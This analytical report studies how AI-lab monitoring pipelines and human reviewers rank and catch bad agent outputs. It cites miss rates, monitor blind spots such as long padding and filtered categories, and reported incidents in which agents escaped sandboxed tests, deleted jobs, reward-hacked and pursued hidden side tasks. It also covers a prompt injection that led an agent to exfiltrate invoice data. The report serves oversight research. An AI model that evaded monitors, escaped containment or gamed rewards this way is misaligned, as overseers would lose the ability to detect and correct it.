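Showing people a machine's reasoning has mostly not helped them spot its errors, though designers often hope it will. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people who saw how the aid worked followed its wrong advice 61% of the time, compared with 51% for those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (2023) varied how much explanation radiologists received with an AI's suggestions on mammograms, and they followed right and wrong suggestions alike regardless of the amount. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, also notes that explanations have often failed to reduce automation bias.

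Explanations have to help people check the advice, but many only make it more persuasive. Si and colleagues gave their crowdworkers an argument for each side of a claim. This reduced over-reliance, but accuracy was no better than with plain search results, which are closer to independent evidence. According to KIberblick, Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the best case for every option or ask for the user's assessment first. Arguments for both sides take longer to read, and the crowdworkers' results give little reason to expect much benefit from them.

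Splitting up the score is an easier change. BrainFacts describes a study of hiring tools in which people relied on the tool more critically when it rated candidates on several factors than when it gave one overall score. A ranker could show its estimates of probability and harm separately, so that a reviewer who sees "unlikely, but serious if true" has some idea what to look for.

### Training and responsibility

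Skitka, Mosier and Burdick followed up the flight experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some learned about automation bias and how to avoid it, while others were only told that they must verify the aid's directives or reminded that they could. The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense, because a trained person can check a directive when it appears, but nothing prompts a check when the aid fails to give one.

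Two-person crews did not do measurably better than people working alone on either kind of error, although they used twice the labour and both members had instructions to monitor the instruments. Two people who rely on the same aid will often miss the same event, and each may assume that the other is watching. Double reading in mammography works differently, since each radiologist is supposed to judge the whole image.

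Letting people see the machine fail may work better than telling them that it can. *Check the box!* (2023), a study of automation bias in hiring, cites earlier experiments in which users who had seen errors during training later checked the system's output more. Dratsch's radiologists instead began with ten correct suggestions in a row. Such training takes little effort, and a team that already uses seeded items could show reviewers afterwards which ones the monitor had missed. The effect may fade if reviewers then go months without seeing an error.

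Telling people that they are responsible has done little. It did not help in the hiring study that BrainFacts describes, and it did not significantly affect the pilots whom Mosier and colleagues held accountable for their performance. Pilots who themselves felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

### Limits on load

Turan only simulated a reviewer who tires, but studies of real reviewers show that having less time makes them more lenient. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After promotion they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Lack of time explains more of this than fatigue does, because an examiner can approve an application more easily than she can find a good reason to refuse it. The same is true of a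 reviewer with a long queue of code changes.

However, a lighter workload does not necessarily eliminate automation bias. In the prescribing experiment, wrong alerts raised omission errors by 33 percentage points in simple cases and by 27 in complex ones, and students acted on false alarms more often in the simple cases. People seem to rely on a machine even when they have time to check it, so limiting their workload works best when combined with something that makes them use the time to check.

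Naito writes the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time each takes and C is the reviewers' total time. If reviewers can only just keep up and the total time needed grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by 2.6 years. Permanently cutting the time needed by 95% delays it by 11.4 years. These figures depend on assumed growth rates, and Naito's own examples are patent offices, courts and journals, where outsiders decide how much to submit. An AI company could also slow its agents down, since it can choose how much they produce. Otherwise it has to hold some outputs back until someone can read them, or let more through unread.

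## Records and tests of ranked review of AI outputs

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic use agents to write code and run experiments, and no person reads most of that work. A monitor usually reads the record of each task, called a transcript or trajectory, after the agent has acted. Both companies have published some figures, which cover fairly well how few transcripts reach a person but include much less about how many bad ones never do.

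### OpenAI's alerts

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for its internal coding agents that reads everything the agent saw and did, including its written reasoning. The monitor had covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months, according to the technology news site IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, and OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed them. No real conversation reached the highest level, meant for rare cases such as an agent that consistently schemes against its users. OpenAI said it sends the more severe cases to a person within 30 minutes.

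"Tens of millions" could mean 10 to 100 million, so between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 trajectories raised a moderate alert. There were about 46 alerts a week, which a small team could read properly. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system, so ordinary work produced fewer.

OpenAI's severity levels work like a fixed threshold. How many cases people see depends on where the company sets the boundary between moderate and low severity. A serious case with a low score would not add to the alert count, so the count would look just as reassuring.

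The monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others that nobody had reported, which is the main evidence on how much it misses. This is a better check than Full Fact's live sessions, because the employees presumably noticed the behaviour without a machine highlighting it. But *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, objects that the result means little if employees catch only the obvious cases. The number of reports matters too. If employees had reported 20 incidents and the monitor had flagged all 20, it could still be missing up to 14% of incidents of that kind.

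### From 100,000 flags to 50 readings

Anthropic reviews AI outputs in several stages. Its April 2026 risk update describes two monitors, both versions of its model Claude. One reads only the agent's output and reasoning, and covers all such traffic from the company's most common agent tools. The other also reads what the agent was responding to. It covers a quarter of the steps in which agents from those tools take an action, plus everything the first monitor flags. Most transcripts contain many actions, so this sample covers most of the material from those tools. Coverage of other internal traffic is much lower, at 0.2% for some of it.

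A second stage filters out common kinds of false alarm. Software summarises the remaining transcripts, which can be very long, and shows researchers the most concerning actions. The researchers read about 50 trajectories a week.

Pistillo and colleagues combine these numbers with later disclosures that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. That implies 50–100 million transcripts a week in total.

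| Stage | Transcripts a week | Share of the previous stage | Share of all transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the monitors | 50–100 million | – | 100% |
| Flagged | about 100,000 | 0.1–0.2% | 0.1–0.2% |
| Left after the second-stage filter | about 5,000 | 5% | 0.005–0.01% |
| Read by a person | about 50 | 1% | 0.00005–0.0001% |

The third row is a rough calculation that applies the filter's April removal rate, 95% of one monitor's flags, to the later total. The volumes cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

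People at Anthropic therefore read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and one in every one or two million transcripts overall. They read 50 a week, which is close to OpenAI's 46 alerts, although Anthropic's monitors seem to cover at least ten times as many transcripts. The number read at Anthropic seems to be limited by how much human review is available. If a week's flags included 60 serious cases, ten would go unread even with a perfect ranking and perfect reviewers.

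### What the second stage discards

Anthropic has tested the first stage most. In the April tests, the monitor that reads both sides of the exchange flagged 94–97% of transcripts in which an agent attempted a hidden side task. The output-only monitor flagged 72% of single artificial outputs with harmful reasoning. On a harder benchmark of 20 cases, the monitor that reads both sides flagged 87%, but only 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless text came first. Real transcripts can be that long or longer, so 63% may be closer to the rate in everyday use.

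The second stage had a much smaller test, in which staff planted five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic. It surfaced four of them. With only five transcripts, the true share it catches could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Anthropic ran no similar test on the second stage for the output-only monitor, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring the effect on recall. It also did no end-to-end testing with transcripts designed to be hard to catch.

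Later tests were less encouraging. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, an analysis of Anthropic's August 2026 report, that the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but in two cases lost most of the true positives. Some filtering is necessary because nobody could read 100,000 flags a week, and any filter will lose some true positives. The first stage's recall is therefore only an upper limit on the recall of the whole system.

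Suppose the first stage flags 90% of bad transcripts, the second stage keeps 40% of those, and reviewers recognise 75% of the bad transcripts they see. The company then catches 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 27% of the bad transcripts, so the end-to-end miss rate is 73%. Someone who knew only the first stage's rate would expect a miss rate of about 10%.

In two real incidents, an early user-tested model, Claude Mythos Preview, inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on Anthropic's computing clusters. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage emphasises the most dangerous possibilities, such as an agent undermining safety research. It says that the deletions clearly went against what users wanted and that it would like the system to surface such cases.

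The monitor had already detected the deletions, so a more sensitive one would not have helped. The problem was a narrow definition of what people should review. Full Fact gives each topic its own places on the morning page, and Anthropic could similarly reserve some of the 50 readings for accidental damage, though this would leave fewer for cases that now rank higher.

### Many chances to catch one problem

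Anthropic argues that its monitoring can be useful without catching every bad action. A model with a harmful tendency would probably act on it more than once, and one detection could be enough to start an investigation. If the system catches 27% of bad transcripts and the model misbehaves ten times, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or about 96%.

This calculation assumes that misses are independent. The two deletion incidents cast doubt on that assumption, since the second stage apparently dropped both for the same reason. If a filter discards a whole category of behaviour, ten attempts are no easier to catch than one. Thezvi similarly considers random losses probably tolerable but predictable ones a real problem.

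The argument is also weaker for irreversible harm, because a second chance to detect it comes too late. Anthropic accepts this and presents the monitoring as a significant defence only against threats it can recover from.

Thezvi would give every output, however harmless it seems, a small random chance of being flagged. Anthropic's fuller monitor reads an extra sample of 0.02% of all traffic, but this can't reveal what the monitor itself misses, so a person has to read some of the unflagged material.

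In related work, Anthropic researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and from automated tests of behaviour, where Claude models also do the scoring. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on the scores, and did not find many important problems that the scores had missed. The strength of that result depends on how many transcripts they sampled at random.

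### The reviewers at the end

Neither company has published a thorough test of its human reviewers. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review steps, as Pistillo and colleagues note, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Summaries make this gap more serious because a researcher may judge a machine-written summary correctly and still pass a bad transcript if the summary left out the important action.

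Anthropic's training environments provide one sign that its reviewers let real problems through. These environments are simulated tasks that a model learns from by trial and error, and some have defects that let the model score well by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, and a person had to decide on each flag. In some cases, reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

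These reviewers erred by trusting the machine too little, whereas people in the experiments on automation bias mostly erred by trusting it too much. The reviewers' error is understandable if most flags are false, because dismissing a flag is then usually right and quickly becomes a habit. A deadline would strengthen the habit, since an upheld flag creates work for someone.

The errors could have had serious consequences. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems to complete tasks. The company's ordinary models did not behave as badly in the same simulations.

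Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. This should lower the reviewer miss rate, but it will also lead reviewers to uphold more false alarms. A second person could re-read a random sample of dismissed flags without knowing the first decision, as the expert does in the Illinois procedure for document review. This would show Anthropic how often its reviewers are wrong and whether the new criteria help.

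### A search that left out some transcripts

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed old transcripts to check whether its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says the company began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure of its own.

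Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents, which the company published on 30 July. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent for the search, and it later reported that the agent had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

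Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that passed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The first search covered 0.03% as many transcripts as the later, wider one but found three of the four known incidents. One of those incidents consisted of four separate runs, so the first search found six bad runs in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 23,500. The wider search found seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. At that rate, a random sample of any practical size would almost certainly have found none.

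But the search missed the fourth incident because it left out that incident's transcript, so reading the 141,000 more carefully would not have helped. Staff found the incident because they needed the transcripts for another purpose, much as a second, independent list of documents can reveal gaps in the first.

The wide search gives fairly good evidence that few other incidents of this kind exist. In a small test, it found all four known incidents, but that result alone is compatible with a recall as low as 47%. The incidents were also very alike, since all of them happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner, where a set-up mistake had left the internet connected. Harm that involved no internet access would probably not have passed the first stage. The second stage relied on a model's reading of the transcripts, and the reasoning in transcripts can mislead monitors.

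### Items that never reach the monitor

Anthropic's regular monitoring had not caught any of the four incidents. In August the company wrote that its work on internal monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. In its letter, Casar's office argues that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That criticism seems fair for the systems in use at the time. In later tests, Anthropic's new monitors, which can block an action before it runs, reliably caught the same behaviour.

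OpenAI had a similar gap. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that the company had reported monitoring more than 99.9% of traffic. Yet the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity tests from which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Both statements can be true because the first was about internal coding agents. The transcripts that investigators received were also missing about 10% of the agents' activity, because the environments had reset or the runs had ended early.

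In a third case, the gap came from a software setting. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a flag meant only for internal use switched off both the blocking of harmful biological content and the logging that would have sent it for review. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could later have a model re-read every human message from the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.

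Recall measured on monitored traffic excludes these misses. If a monitor flags 90% of the bad actions it reads, but 20% of all bad actions happen where it is not running, its real recall is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Of these figures, companies are least likely to know the 20%, the share of bad actions that happen outside monitoring. Charnock and colleagues recommend that independent evaluators work inside the companies and check which traffic the monitors cover, how many flags the filters discard and how quickly people review the rest. METR's first assessment of this type, at Anthropic in March 2026, took three weeks and covered only part of the monitoring. Its published account does not mention any examination of the later review steps.

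### Testing the whole chain

Pistillo and colleagues cite airport screening and clinical laboratories in the United States as precedents for their seeded-item test. Each laboratory must process samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not. Apollo Research has already planted failures in real agent transcripts at OpenAI and Anthropic, but only to test the monitors.

A single end-to-end miss rate would be more informative than anything the companies now publish, but it would not show them what to fix. The GovAI report calls for separate figures for the share of artificial attacks that reach human review and the share of those that reviewers escalate. With the recall figures from the earlier example, 100 planted flaws would produce 90 flags, 36 human readings and 27 correct decisions, so the company could see that the second stage loses the most.

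Those 36 readings would take up most of a week at Anthropic's pace of 50 a week, so the company would need to spread the test out, for example over 12 weeks at three readings a week. The seeds would also have to enter at the start of the chain, because seeds that go straight to the second stage, like Anthropic's five, can't measure coverage or first-stage recall. Some should go into traffic that the company believes it monitors but has never checked.

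Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report how long it takes to deal with a correctly flagged problem. They divide this into the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to repair. Their example is an incident at OpenAI in which an agent reached a chatbot outside the company. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours. Almost 90% of the delay came after human review began, so a faster monitor would hardly have shortened it.

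At Anthropic, people almost always review a transcript within a week, and within a few days when a model is new. That may be fast enough to correct a training problem, but it is far too slow to stop an agent that is deleting files.

A government could also treat a sudden rise in review time as a warning that reviewers can no longer keep up. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff read 50 transcripts a week. At that pace, clearing them would take about two years. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because at Anthropic's April rate the second stage would remove 95% of the flags and leave 250, or five weeks of reading. The company could also move more people to the task, and many of the flags would concern the same event. But a filter tuned on ordinary traffic might discard the wrong flags in an emergency, because the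 common pattern would no longer be a false alarm.

Review time covers only the problems that a monitor flags. A company could improve its average by raising the threshold for flagging, and the problems it then missed would not appear in the figure. The figure is useful only alongside the end-to-end miss rate.

### Check-worthy claims in chatbot answers

The company records concern what agents do, whereas chatbot answers are closer to what fact-checkers usually review because they contain many factual claims. In *WildClaims*, Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025) extracted 121,905 factual claims from 7,587 ChatGPT messages in 3,000 real conversations with users and labelled each claim for check-worthiness.

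That is about 16 claims per message and 41 per conversation. Many appeared in conversations where the user had not asked for information. For instance, someone who asks for a short story set in a real city may form beliefs about the city's history from it. A review team that sampled only questions and answers would miss such claims.

In the same set of conversations, the share with at least one check-worthy claim ranged from 18% to 51% depending on the labelling method, and rose to 76% under a less conservative count. At a million conversations a day, these methods would flag between 180,000 and 760,000 for fact-checkers. Even the lower number is far more than people could read, so the flagged conversations would still need to be ranked.

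*WildClaims* also does not establish how many of the claims were false, so a team ranking them by expected benefit would still need to estimate how likely each one is to be wrong.

### Errors the model is sure about

The easiest way to estimate which answers are likely to be wrong is to use the model's own confidence. Reviewers can start with the lowest-confidence answers, which works well as long as wrong answers tend to have low confidence.

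Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions about company accounts and gets 100 wrong. In 60 of the wrong answers, it had trouble finding the right figure, and its confidence was low. In the other 40, it took a figure from the wrong year and then calculated correctly, so it was as confident as when it is right. If the 300 least confident answers include all 60 low-confidence errors, reviewers who read those 300 will catch 60% of the errors, twice as many as they would by choosing 300 at random. The ranking doesn't help them find the other 40, so they would have to read about 350 of the remaining 700 answers to find half of those errors.

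Reviewing more outputs is therefore a poor way to catch confident errors. Reviewers need a second signal that the model's mistake doesn't affect, such as an automatic comparison of the year in the question with the year in the source. If the model checks its own answer, it may repeat the misreading.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) offers a way to limit confident errors without finding them. A model judges which of two answers is better, but decides only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the comparison goes to a stronger, more expensive model. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

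To measure confidence, the method has the model imitate several human annotators with different preferences and counts how often the imitations agree. To set the threshold, people first label a sample of comparisons. For each possible threshold, the researchers count how often the judge disagrees with people on the comparisons above it, and they add a margin for sampling error. They then choose a threshold low enough to keep many comparisons but high enough to keep disagreement below a chosen limit α. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result satisfies

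share of the judge's decisions that agree with people ≥ 1 − α

where δ is the accepted risk that the sample was misleading.

One test used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. On a subset where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the method guaranteed more than 80% while deciding almost 80% of the comparisons. It did so even when much cheaper models made many of the decisions.

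With 1,000 comparisons and exactly those rates, models would decide 800 and leave 200 for people. Up to 160 of the 800 decisions would go against the human preference, and no person would see them. Some would be matters of taste on which people also disagree. The guarantee limits how many decisions go against the human preference on average, but it does not identify them or prevent them from clustering in one kind of question. It also assumes that new comparisons resemble the labelled sample. If users start asking about a new subject, the team has to label a new sample before it can rely on the threshold again.

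### Dividing preference labels between people and models

Developers need many similar comparisons for training. People or models mark which of two answers is better, and a reward model learns from these labels to score new answers. Human labels are expensive and vary in quality, while labels from a language model are cheap but carry the model's biases.

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, looked for the best way to divide labeling between people and a language model. They collected 10,000 comparisons labeled by both, trained many reward models on different mixtures of the labels, and used the results to predict how well any other mixture would perform. Their system chooses the mixture with the best predicted performance.

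The system estimates how much a human label would improve the final reward model, so it is closer to ranking by expected benefit than to sending people whatever the model finds hardest. Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures scored 7–13% better on a standard test than those trained on labels from only one source. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns. A plausible reason is that models already handle simple prompts well, while people disagree or make mistakes on the most difficult ones, as with item C in the three-item example.

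A later method needed even less human work. In *RLTHF* (2025), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a reward model on labels from a language model. They used its scores to find the comparisons that were probably mislabelled, had people correct those, and repeated the process. On two standard datasets, they matched the results of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human effort.

This saving is possible partly because training can tolerate some errors. If a reward model learns from 10,000 comparisons, a few hundred wrong labels may hardly change its scores, so leaving the model's confident mistakes uncorrected does little harm. But when people review agents' actions, one missed deletion can matter more than thousands of correct decisions. A method that matches full human labelling on average could still miss that deletion, and neither study measured how often people would have caught the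 worst error.

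## What carries over from claims to AI outputs, and a review plan with numbers

The most direct use of the fact-checking method in AI is to check what agents read. A web page can mislead an agent without giving it any instructions, for instance by falsely promising a 90% refund on airline tickets. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) proposes that agents check such claims with the fact-checkers' pipeline, which starts by choosing which claims are worth checking. Schlichtkrull tested 19 models on 60 misleading documents. Without protection, the models passed on 62–98% of the attacks to their users, and with a fact-check they passed on 3–77%. The test did not measure how well a system would choose which claims to check.

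The claims on a web page are ordinary claims, but what an agent writes or does is less like a claim, so each part of the comparison needs its own justification.

### What the two problems share

Fact-checkers and reviewers of AI outputs both have far more items than they can check. But a company can choose an AI system partly for how easy its errors are to spot, while fact-checkers can't choose politicians that way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 tasks. Presumably the second system's errors were easier to pick out in advance.

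People disagree about AI outputs, as they do about claims. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts used a common rubric to rate 280 research projects carried out with AI, and their average kappa was 0.67. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers judged from text alone whether an AI system had followed instructions about how to work. Their kappa was 0.13, and by majority vote they recognised none of the 15 responses that had complied.

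The two studies differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that some disagreement comes from missing evidence, which a company can give its reviewers. Better records would help less in deciding which public claims matter most, so people may disagree less about labels for AI outputs than about labels for check-worthiness.

When faults are rare, agreement between graders can look better than it is. An example from Jarmak (2026), *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, can be applied to 100 outputs. Two graders both pass 85, both fail five, and disagree on the other ten. They agree on 90% of all the outputs but on only five of the 15 that at least one of them fails, and their kappa is 0.44.

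Serious cases are rare in both fact-checking and AI review, and in both, someone may try to hide them. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. When the monitor escalated 88% of routine actions, the tired reviewer approved the malicious one 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the reviewer was still fresh and caught it, but this protection began to fail at about 100 harmless actions. The percentages depend on Turan's assumed fatigue curve. People who spread rumours can flood fact-checkers with claims too, but fact-checkers can ignore most of them, while an agent that asks for permission waits for an answer each time.

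### Where an AI output differs from a claim

If one checker misses a public claim, someone else may catch it, because many people hear it and any of them can object. In the 2016 debates, other outlets picked up many of the claims that any one outlet passed over. An internal code change may have one monitor and no human reader, so a miss is more likely to last. Anthropic's fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months. People do notice some faults when they run the code, and a company can search its complete records again, whereas a remark on local radio may leave no transcript. Random audits therefore matter more for private outputs and are also easier to arrange.

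A sentence takes seconds to read, but *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) cites a coding run that lasted 25 hours. Long work is hard to rank because harm can build up over steps that each look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note mislead the agent into copying raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user has approved the recipient, the agent may use the tool, and the file name is ordinary.

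Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
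| The user's original instruction and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to their combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two displays could be chance.

The linked display takes twice as long to review as the short description, so in a fixed amount of time a reviewer can judge either one request with linked evidence or two from short descriptions. If the requests were all unsafe, she would stop 0.76 on average with the linked display and 0.9 with the short descriptions. The short descriptions would therefore catch more in an unranked pile. Ranking favors the linked display because the next request in the queue is less likely to be unsafe. Once it is less than about two thirds as likely to be unsafe as the first,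 she would catch more by spending all the time on the first.

Many agents still work in short runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Ranking single outputs should work better for these systems than for day-long runs.

A fact-checker can publish a correction after a broadcast, but reviewing an agent's action after the fact can be too late. A backup may restore a database that the agent deleted, but it can't recall an email that the agent sent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), cites an international assessment which found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail. The contrast with claims isn't absolute, because a rumour can provoke violence before anyone checks it, and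 a company can make many actions reversible by having agents work on copies. Actions that remain irreversible have to be selected for review before the agent takes them.

A politician's mistakes are unrelated to those of the software that ranks her claims. But a monitor and the agent it reads may be versions of the same model, so if the agent misreads a specification, the monitor may misread it too and give the work a low score. Such a monitor can still be useful. In tests, one of Anthropic's Claude monitors caught nearly all of Claude's hidden side tasks. However, a side task conflicts with instructions that the monitor can read, and an unintentional misreading may not. Adding more monitors helps little if they all make the same mistake. In another of Jarmak's examples, two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time.

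Training creates another problem with no close parallel in fact-checking. Politicians may learn which wording escapes a detector, but nobody retrains them many times on its scores. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model judged its answer correct. The rewards kept rising while the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the share of right answers eventually fell, a pattern researchers call reward hacking.

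If a company trained its model on its monitor's scores, the remaining faults would increasingly be ones the monitor scores low, so no reviewer would open those outputs. The number of alerts could fall while the ranker miss rate rose. Keeping the review scores out of training reduces this danger, but some remains if the company uses them to choose between versions of a model, since that favours versions whose faults the monitor misses.

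### Ranking within the main oversight designs

Designs for scalable oversight mostly address the difficulty of the work rather than its volume. Those that involve people still need a way to choose what people review.

AI critics are systems that point out flaws in another system's work. If a critic comments on the outputs a ranker selects, each review may catch more flaws. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics on programming and logic problems, with a weaker model judging a stronger model's solutions. In three of five pairings of models, the critic reduced the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7–10 percentage points. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections instead of checking them.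 One critique gave nearly all of the benefit, so longer arguments may not be worth the reviewers' time. The study covered only five pairings and had no human judges, so it doesn't settle whether critics would help human reviewers.

Critics don't help with flaws they can't recognise. *Tampered ML* (2026) had leading models compare pairs of research designs that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and their choices depended partly on the order of the two designs. Real work is harder to judge because it doesn't come with a sound version for comparison.

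In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. About half of the judges started with a wrong belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still only 7.6 points above guessing. Hearing a single AI adviser argue for one answer did not raise accuracy. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% in one setting and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be chance.

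These debates were up to 600 words long. At three minutes each, 1,000 of them would take 50 hours to read, so a company would probably need a ranker to choose which outputs get a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) offers a more hopeful theoretical result, in which a judge needs to inspect only a small part of the transcript. The result concerns formal yes-or-no problems and counts the bits the judge inspects, so it can't be converted directly into minutes of human work.

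Debate can also reduce reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues added a critic that was rewarded for convincing the judge that an answer was wrong, and the judge then stayed reliable for much longer. The trained model reached 74.7% accuracy, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers. In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long texts. Even with a limit, a judge can side with the more persuasive argument when it is wrong.

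Another approach is to check the work in pieces. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and finds the evidence for them strongest in mathematics, where each step can have a checkable answer. Open-ended agent work often lacks such answers. A ranker could choose which steps a person sees, and it should probably favour early ones because early errors in a long plan compound, as Reid and colleagues note. But every step can pass while the work as a whole does harm, as with the auditor's file.

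Of these designs, only approval before action lets a person prevent irreversible harm, and it fails when people approve by habit. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor tested this by giving 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

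The overlap between what people and the classifier missed is more discouraging than the averages, because people blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Requiring both to approve each command would have reduced the share missed only from 11.0%, for the classifier alone, to 10.4%. The testers worked in an artificial environment with little of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product. The volunteers in Hossain's study did much better, stopping 45% of unsafe requests even with the poorest display. But half of the requests they reviewed were unsafe, and people generally miss fewer problems when problems are common.

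People also seem to give more thought to a few large decisions than to a stream of small ones. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of its requests for single actions. In the new default mode, the classifier decides on single actions and returns control to the user after blocking three in a row or 20 in a session. If the classifier lets a dangerous action through, nobody sees it before it runs.

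### A plan for 1,000 reviews

In the running example, a team that spends all 1,000 daily reviews on the highest-ranked outputs sees 80 of the 100 bad ones and catches 60 of them. It could instead review the top 700 outputs, audit 200 lower-ranked ones and use the remaining 100 reviews for seeded items.

| Part of the plan | Reviews | Bad items among them | Caught | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
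| Top-ranked outputs | 700 | 77 real | About 58 | Nearly all of the harm prevented |
| Audits below the cut-off | 200 | About 0.4 real | About 0.3 | An estimate of the ranker's misses |
| Seeded items | 100 | 100 planted | 75 | An estimate of the catch rate |

How many catches the team loses depends on how many bad outputs are at ranks 701–1,000, the 300 places it gives up. The table is based on the assumption that the last 500 of the top 1,000 places contain five bad outputs, spread evenly, so those 300 contain three. Recall then falls from 80% to 77%, and the team catches about two fewer bad outputs a day. If the ranker could not order the top 1,000 at all, the 300 places would contain 24 bad outputs, recall would fall to 56%, and the team would catch only 42 a day. A team can check which case is closer to its own by counting how many of its past catches came from those ranks.

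Only 20 of the 99,000 outputs below rank 1,000 are bad, so 200 purely random audits a day would include one bad output about every 25 days. The team should therefore stratify the audits by rank and pool the results over time. If 16 of those 20 bad outputs are at ranks 1,001–5,000, the 4,300 outputs at ranks 701–5,000 contain 19, including the three that the plan gives up. If half of the audits go there, they will include about nine bad outputs in 20 working days, and reviewers will catch about seven. Scaling up and correcting for what reviewers miss gives an estimate of 20 misses a day, with a 95% range of roughly 8 to 41.

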